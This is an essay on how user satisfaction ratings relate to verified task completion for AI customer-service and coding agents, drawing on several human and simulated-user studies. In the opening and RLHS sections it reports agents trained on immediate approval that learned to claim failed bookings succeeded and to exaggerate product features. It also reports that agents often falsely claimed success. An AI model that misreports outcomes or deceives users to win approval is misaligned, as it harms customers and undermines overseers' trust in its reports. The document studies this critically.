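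The strongest conclusion from comparing blind ratings with checked outcomes is that tuning an agent for satisfaction alone is risky. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant on approval from simulated users who couldn't see its tool calls, and it learned to report failed bookings as successful.

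The advice to check both satisfaction and task completion holds even if the two are moderately correlated, because many satisfied customers would still have failed tasks. But a company that demands high satisfaction on every task would penalize agents for correctly refusing requests, so it needs a separate standard for those conversations.

### When the customer finds out

All of these ratings come from people or models judging the conversation itself. A customer who was happy on Monday may find on Friday that the refund never arrived. If satisfaction then drops, part of the gap between satisfaction and completion comes from asking customers too early.

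The best evidence comes from an experiment with a shopping chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of one language model on another model's judgments. For the first version, those judgments were made right after a conversation. For the second, they were made after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. They decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

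| Chatbot learned from judgments made | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After seeing the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a company that surveyed customers right after the conversation would have seen little difference between the two chatbots. Once buyers knew the outcome, satisfaction with the first chatbot fell by more than a point. That chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it.

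Liang and colleagues found that the immediate ratings for the second chatbot correlated significantly with how well the purchase met the participant's needs, but those for the first chatbot did not. Immediate satisfaction may therefore be a reasonable guide to the outcome only when the agent reports honestly.

The participants weren't spending their own money on these products, and they learned the outcome within the same session. Real customers might react more strongly to a missing refund, or might never connect it with the chat.

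Research on ordinary services suggests that time also changes what people base their ratings on. In *The Temporal Construal of Customer Satisfaction*, Pizzi, Marzocchi and colleagues (2015) concluded that immediate ratings reflect the concrete details of a service, while later ones reflect more abstract features related to the customer's goal. In a summary for Social Science Space (2015), the researchers warned that surveys taken right after a service may overstate the effect of small annoyances and advised companies to survey customers more than once. If the same holds for AI booking agents, a customer who had to give a reservation number three times would mind that less a month later and care more about whether the flight was right.

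Surveying users later would probably make their satisfaction ratings match task completion more closely when the agent has made a hidden mistake. It wouldn't do so when the agent has correctly refused a refund, because the customer still doesn't have the money.

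## People acting as customers and judging the agent themselves

Zhou and colleagues had people play the customers in τ-bench and fill out a survey as soon as they finished talking to the agent. They thought the task had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the checker marked as failures. In 33 percent of the conversations that the checker marked as successes, they thought the task had failed or had succeeded only in part.

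### How the study worked

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Three separate groups each went through all 165 tasks, 50 for the airline and 115 for the shop, which produced 495 conversations. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

Each participant read the customer's instructions in a side panel, typed messages to the agent and ended the conversation when they believed it was finished. The first survey question was whether the agent had completed the task. One of the five answers was "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained". A customer who got an unexplained refusal therefore had to choose another answer, presumably "task failed". The most favorable answer was that the agent had exceeded expectations, so the question wasn't only about the outcome.

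Six questions covered interaction quality:

| Subject | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Four, from "very inefficient" to "very efficient" |
| Number of clarifying questions | Too few, about right, too many |
| Effort of answering them | Low, medium, high |
| Whether the agent felt human-like | No, partially, yes |
| Smoothness of the interaction | Four, from "not smooth" to "excellent" |
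| Willingness to use the agent again | Five, from "absolutely no" to "absolutely yes" |

Participants also scored the agent's overall performance from 1 to 5. This score and participants' willingness to use the agent again are close to measures of satisfaction, although no question used the word "satisfied".

The researchers kept only conversations that passed a quality check by GPT-5, which judged whether participants had played their role properly and answered the survey thoughtfully. One of the researchers also judged 51 of the conversations. GPT-5 accepted 2 of the 11 that the researcher considered bad and rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher considered good. Because GPT-5 also checked whether the survey answers fitted the conversation, it may have removed some customers who disliked a conversation that read well or liked one that read badly.

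### Customers judged passes and failures alike

The agent passed 63.6 percent of its tasks with these customers. Combining that rate with the other reported percentages gives approximately this table, in which the "other answer" column appears to include policy refusals:

| Checker's verdict | Customer judged the task successful | Customer gave another answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 127 | 53 | 180 |
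| Passed | 211 | 104 | 315 |
| All conversations | 338 | 157 | 495 |

Customers thought the task had succeeded in 71 percent of the conversations the checker marked as failed and 67 percent of those it marked as passed. Of the conversations where the customer reported success, the checker marked 38 percent as failed, close to the 36 percent it marked as failed overall. Knowing the customer's report therefore barely helps predict the checker's verdict. With this many conversations, the true rate of reported success could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower for passes than for failures to about 5 points higher, so a strong positive link is unlikely.

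Policy refusals account for part of this. The checker passed 81 percent of the conversations in which customers said a policy had prevented the agent from helping, compared with about 62 percent of those in which customers reported success. Zhou and colleagues found an overall association of 0.168 between the customer's answer and the checker's result, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

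Refusals could also explain many of the 104 passed conversations that customers didn't call successful. Zhu and colleagues' audit of τ-bench implies that about 26 of the 165 tasks should end with the database unchanged. With three attempts at each, those tasks would make up 78 of the 495 conversations.

Ratings of interaction quality and overall performance were also nearly the same whether the checker had passed or failed the task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the checker's verdict is unrelated to the quality people perceive. But customers may still care a lot about success. They thought the task had succeeded about equally often in both groups, so their average ratings would have been similar even if they cared only about success. A better test would compare ratings from customers who thought the task had succeeded with ratings from those who thought it hadn't.

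Bodhwani and colleagues found a similarly weak link between ratings and outcomes but concluded that satisfaction was the unreliable measure. Zhou and colleagues attributed more of the mismatch to the checker. Which explanation is right depends on what happened in the 127 conversations that the customer thought had succeeded but the checker marked as failed.

### Why customers and the checker disagreed

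The checker was probably wrong in some of the 127 conversations. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the highest attainable score is 70 percent in the airline domain and 92 percent in retail, which would explain about 73 of the 180 failures. If customers correctly recognized all 73 as successes, they also reported success in 54 of the other 107 failures, or about half.

This estimate is rough because the limits come from tests with simulated customers, and real people may reach valid solutions that the auditors didn't think of. But faulty tasks could explain all 127 only if they caused nearly twice as many failures as the audit implies.

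In other conversations, the participant may have forgotten part of the instructions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people play customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure:

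| Cause of the failure | Conversations with people | Conversations with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 11 | 22 |
| Customer | 28 | 18 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 4 |

Participants caused most of the task failures themselves, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or following only some of them. In one task, the customer has to hear all the options and prices for a shorter bamboo skateboard, exchange theirs for the most expensive one, and also exchange a garden hose. If a participant forgets the hose, the agent can do everything they ask and still fail the task, even though the participant has no reason to be dissatisfied.

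This kind of failure comes mostly from role-playing, since a real customer who doesn't mention the hose probably doesn't want to exchange it. Zhou and colleagues probably had fewer such failures because they removed people who ignored their instructions, but this quality check is unlikely to have caught every forgotten detail.

The remaining possibility is that the customer was mistaken. Agents falsely claimed success in almost half of the airline and retail failures that Advani studied. Participants who believed such a claim would have reported success. They could see the agent's tool calls, so some could have noticed the error, but they had little reason to check.

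The three explanations call for different remedies. If the checker was wrong, correcting the stored answers would bring completion and satisfaction closer together. If the customers forgot their instructions, that is a reason to test agents with people who have requests of their own. If the customers were mistaken, neither change would help, and a company would need to keep checking outcomes even when customers are happy. Zhou and colleagues did not sort the 127 conversations by cause, so we don't know how many each explanation accounts for.

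### How often people trust a wrong result

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how often people believe that an agent's wrong result is right. In a simulated environment, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution, so their answers measure belief in success rather than satisfaction.

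The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent as it carried out each step. These are the results for the 63 people who could do neither:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct | Trust in the execution matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 48% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 78% |
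| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 51% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | Sound | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Plan a week in Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 37% |

In the last column, a participant's answer matches if they trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. Every currency result was wrong because the plan put both exchanges into a single step and the agent carried out only one. The 48 percent who matched therefore distrusted the result, and the other 52 percent trusted it. For the trip to Japan, the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Participants could have noticed this by carefully comparing the itinerary with the request, but at least 60 percent of those with a wrong itinerary trusted it.

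People trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. They judged somewhat better after seeing the execution, since they trusted about nine in ten of the correct flight bookings but only about half of the currency results. This compares two different tasks, though, and people may be more willing to trust an agent with flights than with money.

Comparing results within a single task is closer to judging individual conversations. In the repair task, 44 percent of the results were correct, and participants were right about whether to trust a result 51 percent of the time. Distrusting every result would have been right 56 percent of the time. In the credit card task, trusting every result would have done exactly as well as participants did. So there is little sign that participants could tell correct results from wrong ones when the request was the same.

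These participants even had a small incentive to pay attention, a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. Participants who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging results (a correlation of −0.20), as were those who were generally more inclined to trust such systems (−0.17).

Letting people intervene had mixed effects. Those who supervised each step got a suitable Japanese itinerary 23 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without supervision. But some people spoiled good plans by editing them. In the alarm task, editing the plan without supervising its execution lowered the share of correct results from 95 to 75 percent. Averaged over the six tasks, people who could both edit and supervise got 56 percent of results right, compared with 54 percent for people who could do neither, and the difference was not statistically significant.

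People also reported more mental work when they were involved in both stages. In *SABER*, asking a simulated customer to confirm every database change raised one model's pass rate by about 11 percentage points. The study by He and colleagues gives reason to doubt that real customers would catch as many errors, and its workload ratings show effort that the simulation couldn't measure. But its agent used a much older model, and editing a plan takes more work than answering yes or no.

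### Trouble that people notice

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Operator, an OpenAI product, controls a web browser, and Manus can also use a computer's files and command line. Each participant was new to such agents and had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked and then filled out the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

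| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

The researchers chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them reasonably well. Their scores were also high, but they reported plenty of trouble. One person complained of getting "almost an overwhelming amount of information" while the agent worked. Several wanted a way to pause or stop the agent. Someone planning a holiday was unhappy that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two. People also found it hard to get small changes made to slides the agent had produced quickly.

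Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator was often blocked while making slides, or asked people to sign in to Google Slides before it had produced anything. One participant compared this to giving someone a job and having it thrown back. Operator's score for slides was the lowest in the study, which suggests that people rate an agent lower when they can see that its work has stopped. However, each score comes from only 9 to 13 people, and the two agents differed in many ways besides their failures.

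Some participants didn't recognize even these failures. Operator tended to freeze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. Shome and colleagues found participants charitable toward both agents even when tasks failed. The researchers suggest novelty may be partly responsible and expect the frustrations to build with longer use. If so, a rating from someone's first hour with an agent may be higher than their rating a month later, even if the completion rate stays the same.

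Shome and colleagues did not report these scores separately for successful and failed tasks, so the scores can't show how closely satisfaction follows completion. Another limitation is that the questionnaire measures usability, and someone can find an agent easy to use but dislike the holiday it plans. The study better shows what a completion score leaves out. Most of the complaints were about control, questions and explanations, and an agent could pass a benchmark that measures none of these.

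### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Most τ-bench results come from simulated customers, so Zhou and colleagues also ran the 165 tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent passed 63.6 percent of tasks with people but up to 77.8 percent with simulators, and its pass rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. The rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, probably because those models struggled to follow complicated instructions.

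The simulators also wrote differently. This table compares people with GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Had fewer than three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Included a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switched to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave only a name and zip code, ran into an authentication error and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same role, explained in full sentences who the customer was and that the order number was missing, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation. The person repeated that it was wrong, but GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that didn't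 match the trip.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode", because they volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. This probably explains part of the higher pass rates. But people acting as customers can also lower the pass rate by forgetting their instructions, as they often did in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. The gap of up to 14 points therefore reflects both the difficulty of serving people and the difficulty people have playing a role.

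The choice of simulator also affects the agent's pass rate. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and had four different models play the customer. GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

On the 18 tasks given to people, the agent's overall success rate was similar with simulated customers (50 percent) and people in the United States (45.2 percent), but there were large differences when tasks were grouped by difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, yet it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. Some of that improvement was likely chance, since the agent may fail a task five times out of five through bad luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for a group of moderately hard tasks, where success fell from 60 percent with simulated customers to 39 percent with people.

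### Different customers, different completion rates

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of people, including speakers of two American dialects in three age ranges and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person attempted four tasks with the same agent.

The agent completed 50.6 percent of tasks for White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent for Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1 versus 33.4 percent), although one of those groups had only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43 and 47 percent, and the differences between countries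 were not statistically significant.

The study reports only the checker's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the groups that the agent served worse were also less satisfied. They may not have been, if they didn't notice the failures. But such group differences can make a correlation across all users misleading. If a group with more failed tasks also tends to give lower ratings for unrelated reasons, completion and satisfaction will be correlated across all users even if nobody's rating depends on success.

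### Language models give higher ratings than people

Zhou and colleagues also had language models fill out the survey. They looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to average for the models they tested:

| Question | GPT-5.1's average compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness (three answers) | 1.11 points higher |
| Willingness to use the agent again (five answers) | 0.83 points higher |
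| Task success (five answers) | 0.15 points lower |

GPT-5.1 thus rated the experience higher than people did, but the outcome slightly lower. A study that used its ratings would find more pleasant but unsuccessful conversations than a study that asked people. The simulators' ratings differed from people's by 22 to 38 percent of the scale on average.

Ratings with errors of this size may still be useful for comparing satisfaction with completion. If a model rated every conversation one point too high, its ratings would correlate with completion just as people's ratings do. The correlation would be wrong if the model raised its ratings more for some conversations than for others, for instance when an agent confidently reported a false success. The average error doesn't distinguish between these cases.

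### What role-playing leaves out

The customers in these τ-bench conversations were only acting, so they had little reason to check the result and may have missed errors that a real passenger would catch. They may also have taken refusals more calmly because they lost no money. Both effects would make their satisfaction depend less on the outcome than real customers' satisfaction does, at least when real customers can find out what happened.

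Some participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues found the agent wordy because the interface showed them its intermediate steps.

The study is also limited because all 495 conversations used the same agent, GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers, so we can't tell from the human ratings whether people would prefer an agent that completes more tasks. GPT-5.2 may write equally fluent messages whether it succeeds or fails, while a weaker agent might fail in ways that customers notice.

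Three conversations per task are also too few to separate the effect of success from that of the task itself. The clearest comparison is between customers who made the same request but got different outcomes. If every task had the same 63.6 percent chance of passing, about 50 of the 165 would still pass or fail all three times, leaving nothing to compare. The real number is probably higher, because some tasks are much harder than others. Each remaining task allows a comparison of at most two customers with a third, who may simply be a harsher judge. In a stronger design, many people would attempt each task and each person would rate several conversations, so that researchers could account for task difficulty and each rater's habits.

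## Comparing whole agents instead of single conversations

Zhou and colleagues collected people's ratings of a single agent, whereas the participants in *Putting HUMANS first* talked to seven voice models. On average, they were more satisfied with the models that got further through their tasks (correlation 0.87). Bodhwani and colleagues had found a correlation near zero between ratings and outcomes in single conversations.

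### Seven voice assistants

The researchers recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific. Each person had one conversation of up to ten minutes with a randomly chosen model and then rated it. They set aside 40 percent of the conversations for tasks that required function calls, such as booking a flight, buying something or changing a calendar. The rest were open chat or discussions with a goal, such as planning a week of meals.

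A program checked each required step of the function-calling tasks, so a model got credit for partial progress. In one task, the participant had just been to a food festival and wanted the assistant to post about it, find and share a post by someone they followed, and like other posts with the same hashtag. These are the averages for the function-calling conversations:

| Model | Task steps completed | Satisfaction (out of 6) | Conversations |
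|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 67.7% | 4.80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 55.7% | 3.52 | 44 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 | 45 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 | 36 |

These participants knew more about the outcome than most customers do, because a panel on their screen tracked the required function calls during the conversation and let them see when a step had failed. They also earned an extra dollar for completing the task. The panel and the bonus probably made satisfaction follow completion more closely than it would for an airline customer who sees only the agent's messages.

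### How strong a correlation of 0.87 is

This correlation of 0.87 is strong by the usual standards, although the researchers describe it as only moderate. *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient* (Rusakov, 2022) gives the rule of thumb in biology that correlations above 0.7 are strong and those below 0.3 are weak. The square of 0.87 is 0.76, so differences in task progress account for about three quarters of the variance in the models' average satisfaction scores.

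This correlation is very uncertain, though, because it is based on seven data points. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.98. Leaving out Ultravox, which came last on both measures, lowers the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out Qwen3-Omni raises it to 0.96.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), a paper on automatic scores for generated text, warns that one very good or very bad system can inflate a correlation. One can instead count how often the better of two systems gets the higher score. The seven voice models form 21 pairs, and in 18 of them the model that completed more steps also had higher satisfaction.

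The researchers highlight two of the three exceptions. GPT-4o mini with separate speech software completed 64.1 percent of the steps and had an average satisfaction rating of 4.27, while Gemini completed 61.2 percent and averaged 4.43. This reversal could easily be due to chance, since the standard error is about 6 percentage points for each completion figure and about 0.2 for each rating.

The other exception is GPT-4o mini audio, which completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni but had slightly lower average satisfaction. The gap in completion is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The model's voice may explain the lower satisfaction. Across all its conversations, 31 percent of critical comments mentioned an inconsistent voice or language, compared with 7 percent for the seven models together.

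Of 621 critical comments, 43 percent mentioned a robotic or unnatural speaking style and 24 percent mentioned a failure to carry out the task. But a common complaint may have little effect on satisfaction. For example, GPT-4o audio drew the most complaints about slow replies and still had the highest average rating. Across the 776 individual conversations, satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with participants' ratings of how effectively the assistant had helped them, and at 0.63 with their ratings of how natural it was. The effectiveness ratings are also opinions, so the 0.78 correlation doesn't show how satisfaction relates to checked outcomes in single conversations.

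It's also unclear whether people were responding to the completed steps. The researchers had tested the same models on 40 tasks from five audio benchmarks, including speech transcription and trivia questions. The participants weren't involved in those tests, yet the models' average scores correlated at 0.85 with their average satisfaction across all conversations. Both the 0.87 and 0.85 correlations may simply reflect which models are stronger overall.

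### Four agents and 400 conversations

An invented example shows how completion can predict satisfaction almost perfectly between agents and hardly at all between conversations. Suppose four airline agents each have 100 conversations, and every customer gives a rating of either 2 or 4 out of 5. The agents that complete more tasks also write more clearly, so more of their customers give a 4. But customers of the same agent are equally likely to give a 4 whether their task succeeded or failed:

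| Agent | Tasks completed | Ratings of 4 after completed tasks | Ratings of 4 after failed tasks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 2.8 |
| B | 40 | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 3.0 |
| C | 60 | 33 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 3.1 |
| D | 80 | 52 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 3.3 |

To compute the correlation between agents, take each agent's distance from the average completion rate, which is 50 percent, and from the average rating, which is 3.05:

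| Agent | Completion minus 50 | Rating minus 3.05 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −0.25 | 7.5 |
| B | −10 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| D | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |

The products add up to 16. The squares of the completion column add up to 2,000, and the squares of the rating column to 0.13. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

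r = 16 / √(2,000 × 0.13) = 16 / 16.12 = 0.99

For the correlation between conversations, pool all 400:

| | Rated 4 | Rated 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 113 | 87 | 200 |
| Task failed | 97 | 103 | 200 |
| All conversations | 210 | 190 | 400 |

When both quantities have only two values, the correlation formula simplifies to:

r = (113 × 103 − 87 × 97) / √(200 × 200 × 210 × 190) = 3,200 / 39,950 = 0.08

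Of the 210 customers who gave a 4, 46 percent had a failed task, slightly below the base rate of 50 percent. The overall correlation of 0.08 comes entirely from differences between the agents. Among the customers of any single agent, the correlation is exactly zero.

### Why averaging and a wide range of agents raise the figure

Individual ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as how strict a customer is or whether they are in a hurry. In the example, ratings of the same agent typically differ from its average by about a point, while the averages of the best and worst agents are only half a point apart. The variation between customers therefore hides most of the difference between agents. Averaging 100 conversations per agent reduces the random variation to about a tenth of a point, which makes the difference between agents visible.

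Averaging over groups can also raise correlations outside AI. *Ecological Correlations and Behavior of Individuals*, a classic sociology paper, reports that race and illiteracy in the United States had a correlation of 0.946 when each data point was a geographic area but only 0.203 when each was a person. A closer parallel is BLEU, an automatic score that compares a machine translation with a reference translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was above 0.9 across whole systems but below 0.5 across single segments of text. In *Putting HUMANS first*, the correlation between satisfaction and rated effectiveness rose from 0.78 to 0.96 when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model.

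The correlation is also higher when the agents' completion rates differ widely. In the example, the average rating rises by 0.008 points for each percentage point of completion (16 divided by 2,000). Agents A and D are 60 percentage points apart, so their average ratings differ by about half a point. If the four agents had completed 47, 49, 51 and 53 percent of their tasks, the same trend would produce a difference of only 0.05 points between the best and the worst. That is half the chance error in each average, so a study of those four agents could find almost any correlation, including a negative one.

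This matters in practice when the candidates are close. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied programs that summarize text. When it compared only pairs of programs with similar scores on ROUGE, a common automatic metric, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgments was near 0. The seven voice models completed between 30 and 68 percent of their steps, a much wider range than a company would usually face when choosing between two leading products. A wide range also helped produce the 0.94 that Bodhwani and colleagues found for 25 agents, and that figure described an LLM judge's ranking, not people's satisfaction.

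Another way to combine the data is to calculate the correlation across all the agents for each request, then average the correlations. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the formula and uses it to compare automatic scores with human judgments of text. With customer-service agents, this method would keep differences in how hard the requests are from affecting the correlation.

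### Which decision each comparison serves

A company choosing between agents A and D needs to compare whole agents rather than single conversations. It could choose by completion rate, without collecting any ratings, and would pick D, which customers also prefer.

The company can't use the 0.99 to determine whether a customer who gave agent D a 4 is on the right flight. Among D's customers, the task failed for 20 percent of those who gave a 4 and 20 percent of those who gave a 2, so the company has to check the reservation.

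A developer can't use either correlation to determine what would happen if agent C completed more tasks. Based on the trend across agents, raising C's completion rate from 60 to 80 percent would raise its average rating by 0.16. But C's customers were equally satisfied after successes and failures, so if the developer fixed the failures and changed nothing else, the average would stay at 3.1. The fix would still be worth making for the people who would otherwise have flown on the wrong day. To find out what raises satisfaction, researchers have to change an agent and ask people to rate it again.

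### Training an agent on results and interaction

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed how Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, dealt with its users. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. They trained the model to find the parts of a program that need editing to fix a bug, and to answer research questions with a search tool.

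The requests were deliberately vague. A language model had shortened the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and the agent could ask a simulated user for the missing details. Each simulated user also had a preference about how the agent asked questions, such as using only multiple choice or putting all the questions in one message.

The reward had three parts:

Reward = result + effort + preference

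The agent earns the result part of the score by completing the task. The effort part adds 0.05 if the user can answer all of the agent's questions from the original bug report. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't or won't answer, and 0.5 for each one that requires the user to find new information. The preference part adds 0.05 if the agent respects the user's preference and subtracts points if it doesn't.

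Suppose an agent solves a task (worth 1 point), respects the preference, and asks one easy question and one that the user can't answer. It earns 1 − 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.95. If it had instead asked a question that required the user to study the code, it would have earned 1 − 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.55.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without some of the rewards. These are the scores on the bug-finding task with vague requests:

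| Rewards used in training | Finding the right functions | Sessions with low user effort | Sessions that followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Result, effort and preference | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
| Result and preference | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Result and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Result only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |

The score for finding functions is out of 100 and penalizes both missed functions and wrong ones. Training on the result alone raised it by 18 points, as much as training with all three rewards did. But the agent trained on the result alone followed users' preferences less often than the original model, and its score for user effort was no better. On the research questions, training on the result alone also improved the answers but cut preference-following from 65 to 48 percent. A developer who measured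 only task completion would have seen the agent improve and missed that it had become harder to work with.

Removing the effort reward halved the share of low-effort sessions but lowered the task score by about three points. Sun and colleagues suggest that without this reward, the agent asked demanding questions that didn't address what was blocking its progress. In preliminary tests without the bonuses and penalties, the agent asked 4.7 questions per session, and about half were good. With both, it asked 1.1, and 93 percent were good.

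None of these scores came from people. The effort measure also overlaps with completion, because a session counts as high effort if the request was vague and the agent got the answer wrong without asking anything.

### How programmers rated three coding agents

In a later version of the paper, the researchers had 33 people with programming experience try the trained agent, the original model and GPT-5. In each session a participant worked on one real software bug with one agent, whose name was hidden. The researchers planned to cover 100 bugs with each agent. Participants could read the full bug report and the correct fix, so they were better able to recognize a failure than most customers are.

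| Agent | Problems resolved | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 3.79 |
| Trained agent | 71% | 3.75 |
| Original model | 70% | 3.45 |

The trained agent and the original model resolved almost the same share of problems, but participants scored the trained agent 0.30 higher. GPT-5 resolved 14 percentage points more problems than the trained agent, but participants scored it only 0.04 higher. A developer looking only at completion rates would have expected a tie in the first comparison and a clear win for GPT-5 in the second.

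Kim and colleagues had also compared two agents with equal completion rates, but their agents were built on unrelated models. Here one agent is a retrained version of the other, so fewer differences besides the retraining could explain the ratings.

The evidence still has weaknesses. The resolution rates appear among the survey results, so they may reflect participants' judgments rather than automatic tests. Participants mentioned rules such as multiple-choice questions only in their comments, so at least some sessions apparently used the kind of preferences the agent had trained on, which would give it an advantage over the other two agents. All the ratings came from 33 people, so one person's tastes could affect several ratings.

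The trained agent asked at least one question in 98 percent of sessions, compared with 35 percent for the other agents. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79 percent of its sessions, and many had complained that the other two asked too few. It asked more easy questions, but also more that took a lot of effort to answer. Some participants found its questions too general or repetitive, and it sometimes kept asking for details participants couldn't provide.

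Demanding questions stayed rare during training, when a language model played the user, so the simulated users were a poor guide to how much effort real people would need. The participants were also working on someone else's bug for $5 a task. Developers who use a deployed coding agent on their own projects might find the same questions easier to answer because they know the code, or they might have less patience for them.

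## Experiments with simulated users who have their own wishes

When two real customers rate an agent differently, they have usually also made different requests or worded the same request differently. With simulated users, researchers can keep the task the same and change only the user. They can also repeat the task with many users and agents for a few dollars a conversation, and they know what each user wanted because they wrote it down beforehand. However, the ratings come from a language model rather than a person.

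### One task, five ways of asking

*PersonaCUABench*, released in October 2026, uses 74 web tasks in 11 domains, such as travel, food and health. In 38 tasks the agent finds information on live websites, and in the other 36 it acts on a copy of a site, for instance by ordering a meal or booking a stay. Each domain has four personas: an expert in the field, an older adult, a young adult and a practical person with a deadline.

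One language model plays all 44 personas. It receives a persona's profile and the original instruction, writes the request in that person's own words, and answers up to five questions from the agent. The agent sees only this conversation. For comparison, each agent is also tested separately with the original instruction word for word. With nine models as agents, this makes 74 × 5 × 9 = 3,330 runs.

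Each run gets two scores. Task completion is the share of the original instruction's requirements that the agent met, or a pass or fail for tasks that act on a site. Satisfaction is the simulated user's rating from 1 to 5 when the agent delivers its result.

| Who asked | Task completion | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction when fully completed | Satisfaction otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.689 | 4.04 | 4.68 | 3.46 |
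| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 | 4.03 | 3.43 |
| Practical person | 0.445 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.12 |
| Young adult | 0.414 | 3.42 | 4.49 | 3.11 |
| Older adult | 0.402 | 3.10 | 4.11 | 2.81 |

Average completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the personas, and each model's score fell by 28 to 45 percent. The agents were only partly responsible for the drop. In 17 percent of the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, the agent missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. For example, one simulated older adult asked for a gym nearby instead of the three businesses named in the instruction. The agent found a gym that satisfied the user but met none of the requirements. In 60 percent of these lower-scoring runs, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got at least one requirement wrong.

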